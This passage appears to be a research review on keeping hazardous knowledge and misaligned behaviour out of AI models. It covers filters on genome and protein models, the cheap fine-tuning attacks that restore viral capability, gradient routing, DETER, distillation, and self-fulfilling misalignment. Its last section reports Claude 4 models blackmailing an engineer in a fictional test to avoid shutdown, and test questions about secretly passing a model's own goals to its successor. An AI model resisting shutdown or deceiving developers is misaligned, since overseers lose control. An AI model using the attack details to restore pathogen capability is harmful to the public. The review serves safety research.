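Black, Hanke and colleagues (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning could reverse the exclusion in Evo 2. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4.

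On 12 human viruses that none of the models had seen, Evo 2 began with a perplexity of 3.83, barely better than guessing. The control reached 3.73 and the model trained on human viruses reached 3.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model trained on human viruses reached 2.16 on the 110 genomes it had trained on, so it had learned those genomes far better than viruses in general.

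Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 evade antibodies. They scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, although it had not been trained on this virus, while the original and the control did no better than guessing. A specialised program scored 0.8. The attack therefore restored some ability, but less than existing tools offer for this task.

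In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of such attacks and how far the restored ability spread. They fine-tuned the same model on groups of related viruses, leaving out one species. After 0.72 processor-hours, or about $3 at $4 an hour, the model predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. When they left out a whole genus, a wider group of species, recovery was much weaker. Perplexity on the missing genus fell by about 20% in one case and did not fall significantly in another. An attacker could therefore do without data on some species but would still need data on their close relatives.

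They then tested how well Evo 2 ranked mutations in human viruses by their effects. The score was the ranking's correlation with laboratory measurements, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Fine-tuning for 28.9 processor-hours, or about $116 at the same price, raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

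Wei and colleagues got nearly the same score, 0.159, without changing Evo 2. They used a small set of laboratory results to train a linear probe that predicts the effects of mutations from the model's activations. They conclude that useful signals about viruses remained in the model despite the filter. But part of the score came from the laboratory results, since a probe on a text model not trained on DNA sequences reached about two thirds of it. All these correlations are modest, and the researchers say the model's abilities are still limited and not readily exploitable.

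### A controlled test on protein models

Neither study of Evo 2 had an unfiltered copy of the model for comparison, so the researchers could not tell how much ability the filter had removed or whether the attacks had restored all of it. To find out, Maiwald and colleagues trained matched models from scratch, using the design of ESM-2. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. An ESM-2 model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings, much as a text model predicts words.

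The researchers trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on a public collection of about 50 million protein sequences and others on filtered versions of it. They defined six nested tiers of sequences to exclude and used the four widest as filters.

| Tier | What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of collection |
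|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and similar non-viral ones | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The researchers used the two narrowest tiers, for officially listed pathogens and influenza A, only to group the test sequences. At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered, tier 0 and tier 1 models.

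At every model size, filtering made the models worse at predicting hidden letters in viral protein sequences but barely changed their loss on other proteins. On viral proteins, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. This matches what Rathi and Radford found for medical text.

The same thing happened when the models ranked mutations by their effects. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation with laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 for viral proteins, while the tier 1 model's rose by 0.071. For other proteins, the two correlations rose almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. On a third task, predicting which distant parts of a folded protein touch, the largest tier 1 model lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 on others.

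Wider filters removed more ability, but with diminishing returns. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but increased the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

The effects behind these averages varied widely between kinds of virus. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss in the largest tier 1 model. They were also the only family with a statistically clear fall in mutation scores. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so filtering could remove more ability there than for viruses those models already handled very poorly.

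Narrow filters mostly affected performance on the virus families they removed. A model trained without human viruses still performed about as well on other viruses, and training on those other viruses did not make up for the missing families. This is some evidence that models will not rebuild missing knowledge from related material, although predicting protein sequences requires much less reasoning than answering a scientific question.

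The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral sequences until they matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows what the computation they reported for the tier 0 models would cost at their price of $4 per processor-hour. The costs are ranges because they tested each model only every few hundred steps or more.

| Parameters | Cost to restore prediction of hidden letters | Cost to restore mutation ranking |
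|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1.00 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The recovery was nearly complete. After the same further training on laboratory measurements, the recovered and unfiltered models with 3 billion parameters scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins. The attack slightly reduced performance on other proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on viral proteins.

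Some ability returned even without viral data. Further training on measurements from non-viral proteins raised the largest filtered model's score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. The score was still 0.091 below that of an unfiltered model given the same further training.

Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found in language models. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens, because they learn more from each example. The larger models did improve faster, but not by enough to make up for the wider gap they had to close.

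Filtering might give very large models useful protection if the computation needed to undo it keeps rising with model size. Between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, a 20-fold increase, the computation needed to restore hidden-letter prediction rose 32- to 83-fold. If that trend continued, restoring it in a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $10,000 to $70,000, which would deter many individuals but not a well-funded group. The trend may not hold so far beyond the measured sizes, or apply to language models.

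The study has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once. They also trained the models for less time than the original ESM-2, which probably made the filter look weaker than it would in a fully trained model. ESM-2 models are also relatively poor at viral proteins. The tests measure prediction, and no established method converts those scores into a risk of harm. The filter may also be easier to defeat than the results suggest, because the researchers tried only one kind of attack and acknowledge that others may take fewer resources.

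### Supplying the missing information

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with the 1,000 questions that Claude had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models had scored close to chance on these questions, but they answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

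Filtering could hardly have prevented this, because it removes facts about one subject but the model still learns to read and to find an answer in a passage. The test was also easy, since Claude had instructions to write questions that a non-expert could answer from the abstract. Planning a long experiment from dozens of papers would require much more background knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether a filtered model could do it.

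Circuit breaking worked better here. Filtered models with circuit breaking largely failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of the subject, wherever the information came from. The combination also helped against prompts with 16 example questions and answers, which had raised the scores of models protected by filtering alone.

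But fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking, and supplying the text gets around filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking. An attacker who controls the model's parameters can do both, so adding circuit breaking to a filtered open-weight model protects against supplied text only until someone fine-tunes the model. The combination is more promising for a closed model, whose users cannot change the parameters freely.

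*Deep Ignorance* argues in a footnote that we shouldn't worry too much about search tools, because a person who can search for dangerous information could read it without the model, so the model would add little. This is plausible if the model only repeats what a document says, but not if it can combine many documents, correct the user's mistakes and carry out parts of the work.

### Is raising the cost enough?

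In late 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who had led the pretraining and filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, reconsidered both that argument and the paper's general tone. He worried that the paper had been too optimistic about filtering. He wrote that it had emphasised what filtering could do when it should have emphasised that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them or supply the information in the prompt. He also thought the footnote about search tools had relied too much on the chatbots of mid-2025. He already knew how to write code but still got an enormous amount of help from AI agents that ran experiments around the clock, so access to information no longer seemed a good measure of how much a model could add.

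O'Brien did not withdraw the finding that filtering prevents models from learning a subject, but now claimed that strict filtering might work for a time and would stop working as models became more capable. A lasting solution would have to stop an open-weight model both from learning the dangerous material and from reasoning about it when a user supplies it. O'Brien thought this would take new science, not just more use of known techniques, and urged developers of open-weight models to invest in it at once.

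Some readers disagreed, mostly about how developers behave, but none disputed that fine-tuning and supplied documents can get around filtering. One asked which companies were treating filtering as a complete solution, having seen few public statements about it from open-weight developers. Another argued that companies which advertise filtering tend to release weak models, so it matters little whether their filters work. O'Brien answered that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer Moonshot AI had publicised its filtering, was hard to dismiss as inconsequential. The critic replied that the downloadable version would probably be weaker than the one Moonshot had demonstrated. A third reader had become more optimistic about filtering.

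The better defence of filtering is that it can be useful without being unbreakable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filters on biological models as measures that slow down or deter attackers rather than block them. Someone who downloads an unfiltered model with its refusals removed can ask a dangerous question straight away. With a filtered model, the same person first has to find suitable data, learn how to fine-tune the model and check that the result is correct, and many would give up or make mistakes.

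How much this delay helps depends on the attacker, and two things make it less useful. First, AI coding agents can now do much of the technical work, which GovAI lists among the ways that language models increase the risk from biological models. Second, once one person restores the missing knowledge, they can upload the new parameters for everyone else to download. A price of $80, or even $70,000, is therefore a weaker barrier than it would be if every attacker had to pay it.

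Lack of data may be a stronger barrier to restoring filtered knowledge than lack of computing power. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed sequences from a particular virus family to perform well on that family, so restricting access to those sequences could make a filter much harder to undo. That could work for newly collected data, but most of the sequences relevant to protein models are already public.

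## Can hazardous knowledge be confined or suppressed during pretraining?

A filter lets through any hazardous text that its classifier misses, and fine-tuning can teach the model what the filter removed. Three newer methods try to improve on filtering by using the hazardous text instead of discarding it. Gradient routing confines what the model learns from that text to parameters that the developer can delete. DETER trains the model on a filtered corpus but periodically makes it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Distillation trains a new model to imitate one that has unlearned the hazardous subject.

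### Gradient routing

Ordinary training updates each parameter using its gradient, which is how much a small change in the parameter would change the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking part of this update depending on the text. In its simplest form, the change to parameter *θ*ⱼ after reading text *x* is

Δ*θ*ⱼ = −*η* × *m*ⱼ(*x*) × ∂*L*(*x*)/∂*θ*ⱼ,

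where *η* sets the size of each step and *m*ⱼ(*x*) is a mask. In ordinary training the mask is always 1. For hazardous text, gradient routing sets it to 0 for everything except a small reserved group of parameters, so only that group learns from the text. After training, the developer deletes the group.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up about a fifth of the total. When every such story had a label, filtering held up best against retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at the other stories.

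In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "influenza", to a small part of the first eight layers. Deleting that part raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The effect became selective only after a short round of repair training on web text, which makes the result less impressive. Even after the researchers then retrained the model on two biology documents, its loss was 0.18 above the original level on biology papers and only 0.03 above it on web text.

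Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage with a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled as hazardous updates only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as harmless passes through the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the others learn to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

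The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and used SGTM to try to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also excluded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given loss on other subjects, the SGTM model was worse at biology than both filtered models. But it learned general subjects more slowly, which the researchers equate to wasting 5% to 6% of the training computation.

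They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it matched the unfiltered one. SGTM took 92 million biology tokens to undo, the same as the stricter filter. The weaker filter took 85 million and the unlearning method RMU took 13 million. Some of SGTM's resistance came from the model being slightly worse overall. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early to match SGTM's general loss, its advantage over the weaker filter disappeared later in fine-tuning. The case for gradient routing therefore depends less on tamper resistance than on how well it works when labels are missing.

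### Hazardous text without a label

Filtering and gradient routing both let unlabelled hazardous text into ordinary training, but it does less harm under gradient routing. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. The reserved parameters first learn from the labelled examples to predict text on the hazardous subject. They then help predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves less error for the other parameters to learn from.

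One demonstration routed only the token "California" to a single number in a model's activations. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which had been routed.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge still escapes into the rest of the model:

leakage = hazardous tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled hazardous tokens in the training data.

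The experiment used models trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the hazardous subject. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the second count as a share of the first, was 0.7%. For a filter, it is 100% by definition. In models with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, but it was higher in smaller models. However, Spanish is an easy subject to isolate, because many of its tokens never appear in English.

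*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, using a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The researchers added four small modules to each layer, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They removed half of the labels and trained models with 400 million parameters. With all four modules switched off, the GRAM model predicted text on the four subjects only as well as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training. A filtered model did as well as an unfiltered one 85% of the way through. On general text, GRAM did slightly worse than filtering, at 96% against 99%.

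A model that matches an unfiltered one 60% of the way through its training may still know little about virology. Much of any virology paper is ordinary English, which a model can learn to predict from other text. Roland and colleagues suggest that ordinary English accounts for most of what small models learn about any subject.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers withheld labels roughly at random, so the unlabelled text closely resembled the labelled text. A real classifier might miss a whole topic or every document in some language. The "California" result suggests that absorption extends to related material, but nobody has shown that it would cover an entire missed topic or language.

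### A full model and a restricted one from the same run

A developer who wants to give trusted users a more capable model would normally have to train a second one. With gradient routing, the developer can keep the reserved parameters in one copy and delete them from another.

Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters, using 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million on each of the four subjects. The main part of each layer is always active. A module is active on text about its subject, and occasionally on general text, so that the model works with or without the module. Text on the four subjects also updates the main part half the time, which improves the model's general knowledge but lets the main part learn some of the restricted knowledge.

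The researchers compared five versions, one with no modules and four with a single module each. Producing these by filtering would take five training runs, while GRAM took one run that used the same computation as training an ordinary model. The modules can also be combined, so four of them allow 2⁴ = 16 versions. When the training data was completely labeled, the restricted versions performed about as well as filtered models on general text and about as poorly on the removed subjects.

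Roland and colleagues tested a simpler alternative to GRAM, in which they trained a model on filtered text and then trained a small add-on for each subject. It matched GRAM when the labels were complete. But its performance generally fell when several add-ons were active at once, and it did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing.

GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Both methods fell further behind the unfiltered model on the removed subjects as size increased. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Their fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens per subject, which they describe as a limited adversary. They did not test whether post-training would weaken the separation.

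All these models learned with gradient routing from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to models that had already finished pretraining. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks (experts) and a router that selects a few of them for each token. It has four steps:

1. Find the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, copy them, and weaken the originals.
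2. Continue training so that hazardous text updates only the copies and general text updates only the original experts. Train the router to send hazardous text to the copies.
3. Delete the copies to make the restricted model.
4. Use a light round of RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.

On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, deleting the copies lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, the REX model's biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. After correcting for guessing, the share of questions it could answer rose from about 10% to 24%. With the same fine-tuning, the score for the best of nine unlearning methods rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

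This tests the developer's own post-training, which in REX the developer does with the copies attached. The copies absorb much of the relearned knowledge, and the developer deletes them before release. An attacker would instead train the restricted model directly on biology, and might recover more. The use of RMU is another reason for caution, since it tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

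### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, reserves no parameters. It combines ordinary training on a filtered corpus with occasional steps in the opposite direction. With the simplest training algorithm, the two kinds of step would be

ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*ℓ*(*θ*; *B*)

suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *cη*∇*ℓ*(*θ*; *B*ꜰ).

Here *ℓ* is the loss, ∇*ℓ* is its gradient, *B* is a batch of filtered text, and *B*ꜰ is a batch of removed documents. The constant *c* sets the strength of the suppression. The second step is gradient ascent, which tends to damage a finished model, but during pretraining the ordinary steps that follow can repair some of that damage.

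The researchers ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-scoring ones, which made up 20% of the corpus. They used the most medical quarter of these for suppression, with one suppression step for every 50 ordinary steps. The training algorithms keep a running record of past gradients, and the two kinds of step needed separate records. With a shared record, suppression looked far stronger at first, but nearly all of the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the record also did much more damage to the model's performance on biology.

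The table shows how many tokens of medical papers it took for each model to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The last two columns show how much each method raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions above the unfiltered model's.

| Parameters | Tokens to undo filtering | Tokens to undo DETER | Biology loss, filtering | Biology loss, DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | +0.49 | +1.01 |
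| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | +0.30 | +0.73 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | +0.44 | +0.59 |

DETER's advantage over filtering rose from about 3 times to 20 times as the models grew. It harmed biology performance more than document filtering did at every size, although at the largest size it did less damage than removing medical tokens (+1.01) or RMU (+1.13). The gap in biology may have been narrower at that size partly because the researchers used a gentler setting, reducing *c* from 5 to 3. Starting suppression later, after 60% of pretraining, made the 521-million-parameter model harder to retrain but raised its biology loss from +0.70 to +1.02.

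Even after a twentyfold increase, the 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. Training on them takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A single data-centre processor can do that in under a minute.

DETER's advantage also narrowed when Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models and tested them on medical questions. By the end, when the attack had used data equal to about 0.08% of the pretraining data, DETER was still ahead of document filtering but no better than token removal, which caught up sooner in the larger model. This considerably weakens the main result, which is based only on loss. The researchers suggest combining DETER with token removal but have not tried it.

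Labelling mistakes also do more harm with DETER than with filtering. If a harmless document is wrongly flagged, filtering only leaves it out, but DETER may train the model to be bad at it. Glarou and Jaggi therefore chose a strict threshold for selecting the suppression documents. In a test sample, 94% of the documents above the threshold were medical, but only 51% of all the medical documents were above it.

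### Distillation from an unlearned model

The models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that were slow to relearn Korean and arithmetic came from distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token. The student minimises

*L* = Σ *p*ₜ(*v*) log(*p*ₜ(*v*)/*p*ₛ(*v*)),

where *p*ₜ(*v*) and *p*ₛ(*v*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *v*, and the sum covers every possible token.

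To find out why a student lacks knowledge that its teacher only suppresses, the researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on English only, which made it an ideal teacher with no Korean to suppress. They then trained two students to match its outputs. One had already learned English and Korean, and the other started with random parameters. Both matched the teacher almost perfectly on English and Korean text. When the researchers then fine-tuned them on Korean, the first student relearned it quickly, while the second took about as long as the teacher.

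The students behaved alike and had the same teacher, so the difference must have come from their starting parameters. Matching the teacher's outputs had changed what the first student did with Korean but had not erased its knowledge of the language. The second student started without that knowledge and learned very little from the outputs.

In practice, developers have to use an unlearned model as the teacher because they have no ideal one, so the result depends on how good the unlearning was. In one arithmetic experiment, the model was meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills it should have kept, compared with 80% for another method, and the student trained from the RMU teacher was less resistant to relearning.

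Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They replaced its parameters *θ* with

*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*,

where *N* is random noise and *β* sets its scale. If *α* is 0, nothing changes, and if *α* and *β* are both 1, the student starts from scratch. Higher values of *α* made the subject harder to relearn but required more distillation. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because only the unlearning step uses them.

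That computation is in addition to what the developer used to train the original model. However, many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and for them the unlearning step would be the main extra computation.

The results were weaker in a more realistic test, in which the researchers applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, and used the WMDP questions on biology and computer security. The method slowed relearning in both subjects but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off between the two. The researchers think they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used for pretraining. The strongest evidence therefore comes from small models and from subjects, such as Korean, that are easy to separate from other knowledge.

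### Comparing the three methods

| | Gradient routing | DETER | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Many, but some can be missing | Scores for the whole corpus | About 0.01% of the data |
| Extra computation | About 5% for the same general loss | About 2%, and 33% to 50% more memory | 60% to 80% of a filtered training run |
| Collateral loss | Slightly worse on general text | Worse at biology than with document filtering | MMLU 4.88% lower in Gemma-2-2B |
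| Largest language model | 5 billion parameters, or 35 billion with REX | 1 billion | 2 billion |

The figures come from different subjects and attacks, so they do not show which method is hardest to undo. Glarou and Jaggi list a comparison with SGTM as future work. For a closed model, gradient routing has the clearest practical advantage, because one training run can serve both trusted users and the public. It has also been applied to the largest models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses it in models of up to 32 billion parameters, though on behaviour instead of knowledge.

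Distillation suits a developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data and has few labels. DETER suits a developer who already filters the data, trusts the classifier and wants to make an open-weight model somewhat harder to retrain.

None of the three methods solves the problem of overlapping subjects, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible with any method. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be as vulnerable as filtering to users who supply the missing information in the prompt, and recommend using SGTM alongside other safeguards.

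## Does filtering prevent bad behaviour as well as dangerous knowledge?

Behaviour is harder to filter out than knowledge, because a propensity such as deception isn't confined to one topic. A model might learn it from a novel, a research paper on AI safety or, in some experiments, a list of numbers.

### How text about AI could teach misbehaviour

If a passage begins "You are an AI assistant", a base model's continuation depends partly on how its training data describes AI systems. Many of these descriptions, which include science fiction and warnings from researchers, involve machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that training on such text makes a model more likely to act that way. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher whose 2025 essay on the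 idea helped to inspire later experiments, described it as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

The proposed mechanism is out-of-context learning, in which a model absorbs a statement during training and later applies it without anyone repeating it. For example, a model trained on many articles about AI systems that hide their reasoning might hide its own when told that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when asked to play a character. Post-training strengthens one character, but the model may fall back on its prior in situations that post-training did not cover.

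Anthropic reached a similar explanation for why its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, while in the test the model acted on its own with tools. They believe Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems in such stories do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the hypothesis, but they had no version of Claude trained without science fiction, so they could not show that such stories caused the behaviour.

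### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test. Their models were the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and had much the same set-up. The last 50 billion tokens, in a stage called midtraining, came from longer and better documents. Only the text about AI differed between models.

Their filter uses keywords, not a classifier. It removes any document that contains a term from its lists, which include fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the names of AI companies, and technical terms such as "large language models". It also removes documents that contain both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". The researchers wanted to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of text about hostile AI and similar beings while removing less than 10% of the corpus. The final version flagged 9.30%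 of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which they replaced with other documents from the corpus. The filter was imprecise and removed, for example, a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. The researchers consider the filter unsuitable for commercial use.

They also had language models write millions of documents, such as research papers, news articles and film summaries, about AI systems facing a difficult choice. The AI does what its developers would want in one set of documents and misbehaves in the other. Each document explains why the AI rejected the alternative. The researchers added one set or the other to the unfiltered data, where it made up about 1% of the tokens (5 billion in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining).

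The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents cover only the situations in the article and podcast questions, so the textbook questions test whether the effect extends to other situations. The researchers averaged the results over eight versions of each prompt, half with the options reversed.

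The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent. The last column gives results after post-training, without a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation).

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
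| Unfiltered, with aligned AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Filtered, with aligned AI added | 4.2 | 4.0 | 15.6 |

Filtering lowered the base model's rate on the article questions by about 14 points, and adding aligned documents lowered it by about 36. Adding misaligned documents raised it by 6 points on those questions but had almost no effect on the textbook questions.

A model that picks at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so these rates suggest that the unfiltered model only slightly preferred good behaviour and the model trained on extra misaligned documents had no preference. Models that received the misaligned documents only late in training provide better evidence that bad examples do harm. They chose the misaligned action 67.2% of the time when the researchers added the documents during midtraining alone, and 73.5% of the time when they added them in a final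 billion tokens after midtraining.

### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations followed by direct preference optimisation. Both interventions still had an effect, but a smaller one. Depending on the system prompt, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 22 to 29 points less often than the unfiltered one, down from 36 before post-training. The filtered model's advantage fell from 14 points to between 4 and 10.

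The advantage was largest when the system prompt described the models as AI assistants. This prompt raised the unfiltered model's rate from 34.9% to 41.0% but hardly changed the filtered model's. This is consistent with the unfiltered model having learned to associate AI with misbehaviour.

After post-training, the model that had trained on misaligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, which goes against the hypothesis. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour made it easier to target in post-training, as other groups have found with toxic text. However, models that received the same documents late in training still chose the misaligned action more often than the unfiltered model, about 45% of the time. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

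The post-training was also simpler than what large companies use. Its safety examples mostly covered toxic language and dangerous requests, whereas the test covered deception and power-seeking. Safety training that addressed those behaviours more closely might have removed more of the differences between the models.

The questionnaire measures which of two actions a model selects when shown both, but a model could select the right one and still act differently during a long task. The synthetic documents were also generated from the article questions, with thousands of documents for each, so part of the fall from 45% to 9% reflects preparation for those specific questions. The textbook questions reduce this worry but do not remove it, because the same model wrote both sets in the same format.

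The questions distinguish good behaviour from bad. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. But this also means a capable model can easily tell which answer the testers want.

### Why good examples did more than filtering

Filtering can remove bad examples of AI behaviour, but it does not supply better ones. The filtered model had seen almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations, and its answers on personality tests moved closer to random. The aligned documents gave the model a definite expectation of how an AI behaves. Many of them also describe an AI that considers the harmful action and decides against it, so the model learned both what the temptation looks like and a reason to resist it.

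The comparison also favoured the added documents, because they targeted the situations in the test, while the filter removed a broad mixture of text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that when researchers use synthetic documents to teach a model a false fact, consistency and directness matter much more than realism. That may be why a small, uniform set of documents could outweigh a larger and more varied body of web text. Tice and colleagues found that less direct material, such as classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion, worked much less well.

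Filtering contributed little once the aligned documents were added. It lowered the base model's rate from 9.2% to 4.2%. After post-training, the filtered version did slightly better with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers (7.3% against 9.3%) and slightly worse without one. The researchers concluded that the gain did not justify the difficulty of filtering at scale or the risk of losing useful text. However, filtering lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by only about 1 point, while adding aligned documents to unfiltered data lowered it by 2 to 4 points.

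They still see a use for filtering technical details that could help a model escape control, such as how developers monitor its written reasoning. This again means filtering knowledge, because it aims to keep the model from learning how the monitoring works.

### Larger models and realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then trained to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

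On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversation, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents behaved about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models carried out tasks as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent idea for the model, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly.

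OpenAI did not test filtering, and all three copies had already trained on ordinary web text. But if adding hundreds of thousands of documents about misbehaving AI does not make an agent behave worse, filtering such documents out of its web training data may not improve its behaviour much.

Anthropic had more success with good examples. Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail, and they report that such gains persisted through reinforcement learning. In related work, Anthropic trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents explaining its intended behaviour. This reduced misalignment in agents at every amount of later fine-tuning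 tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. These documents explain the principles behind good behaviour, which might partly explain the difference from OpenAI's result.

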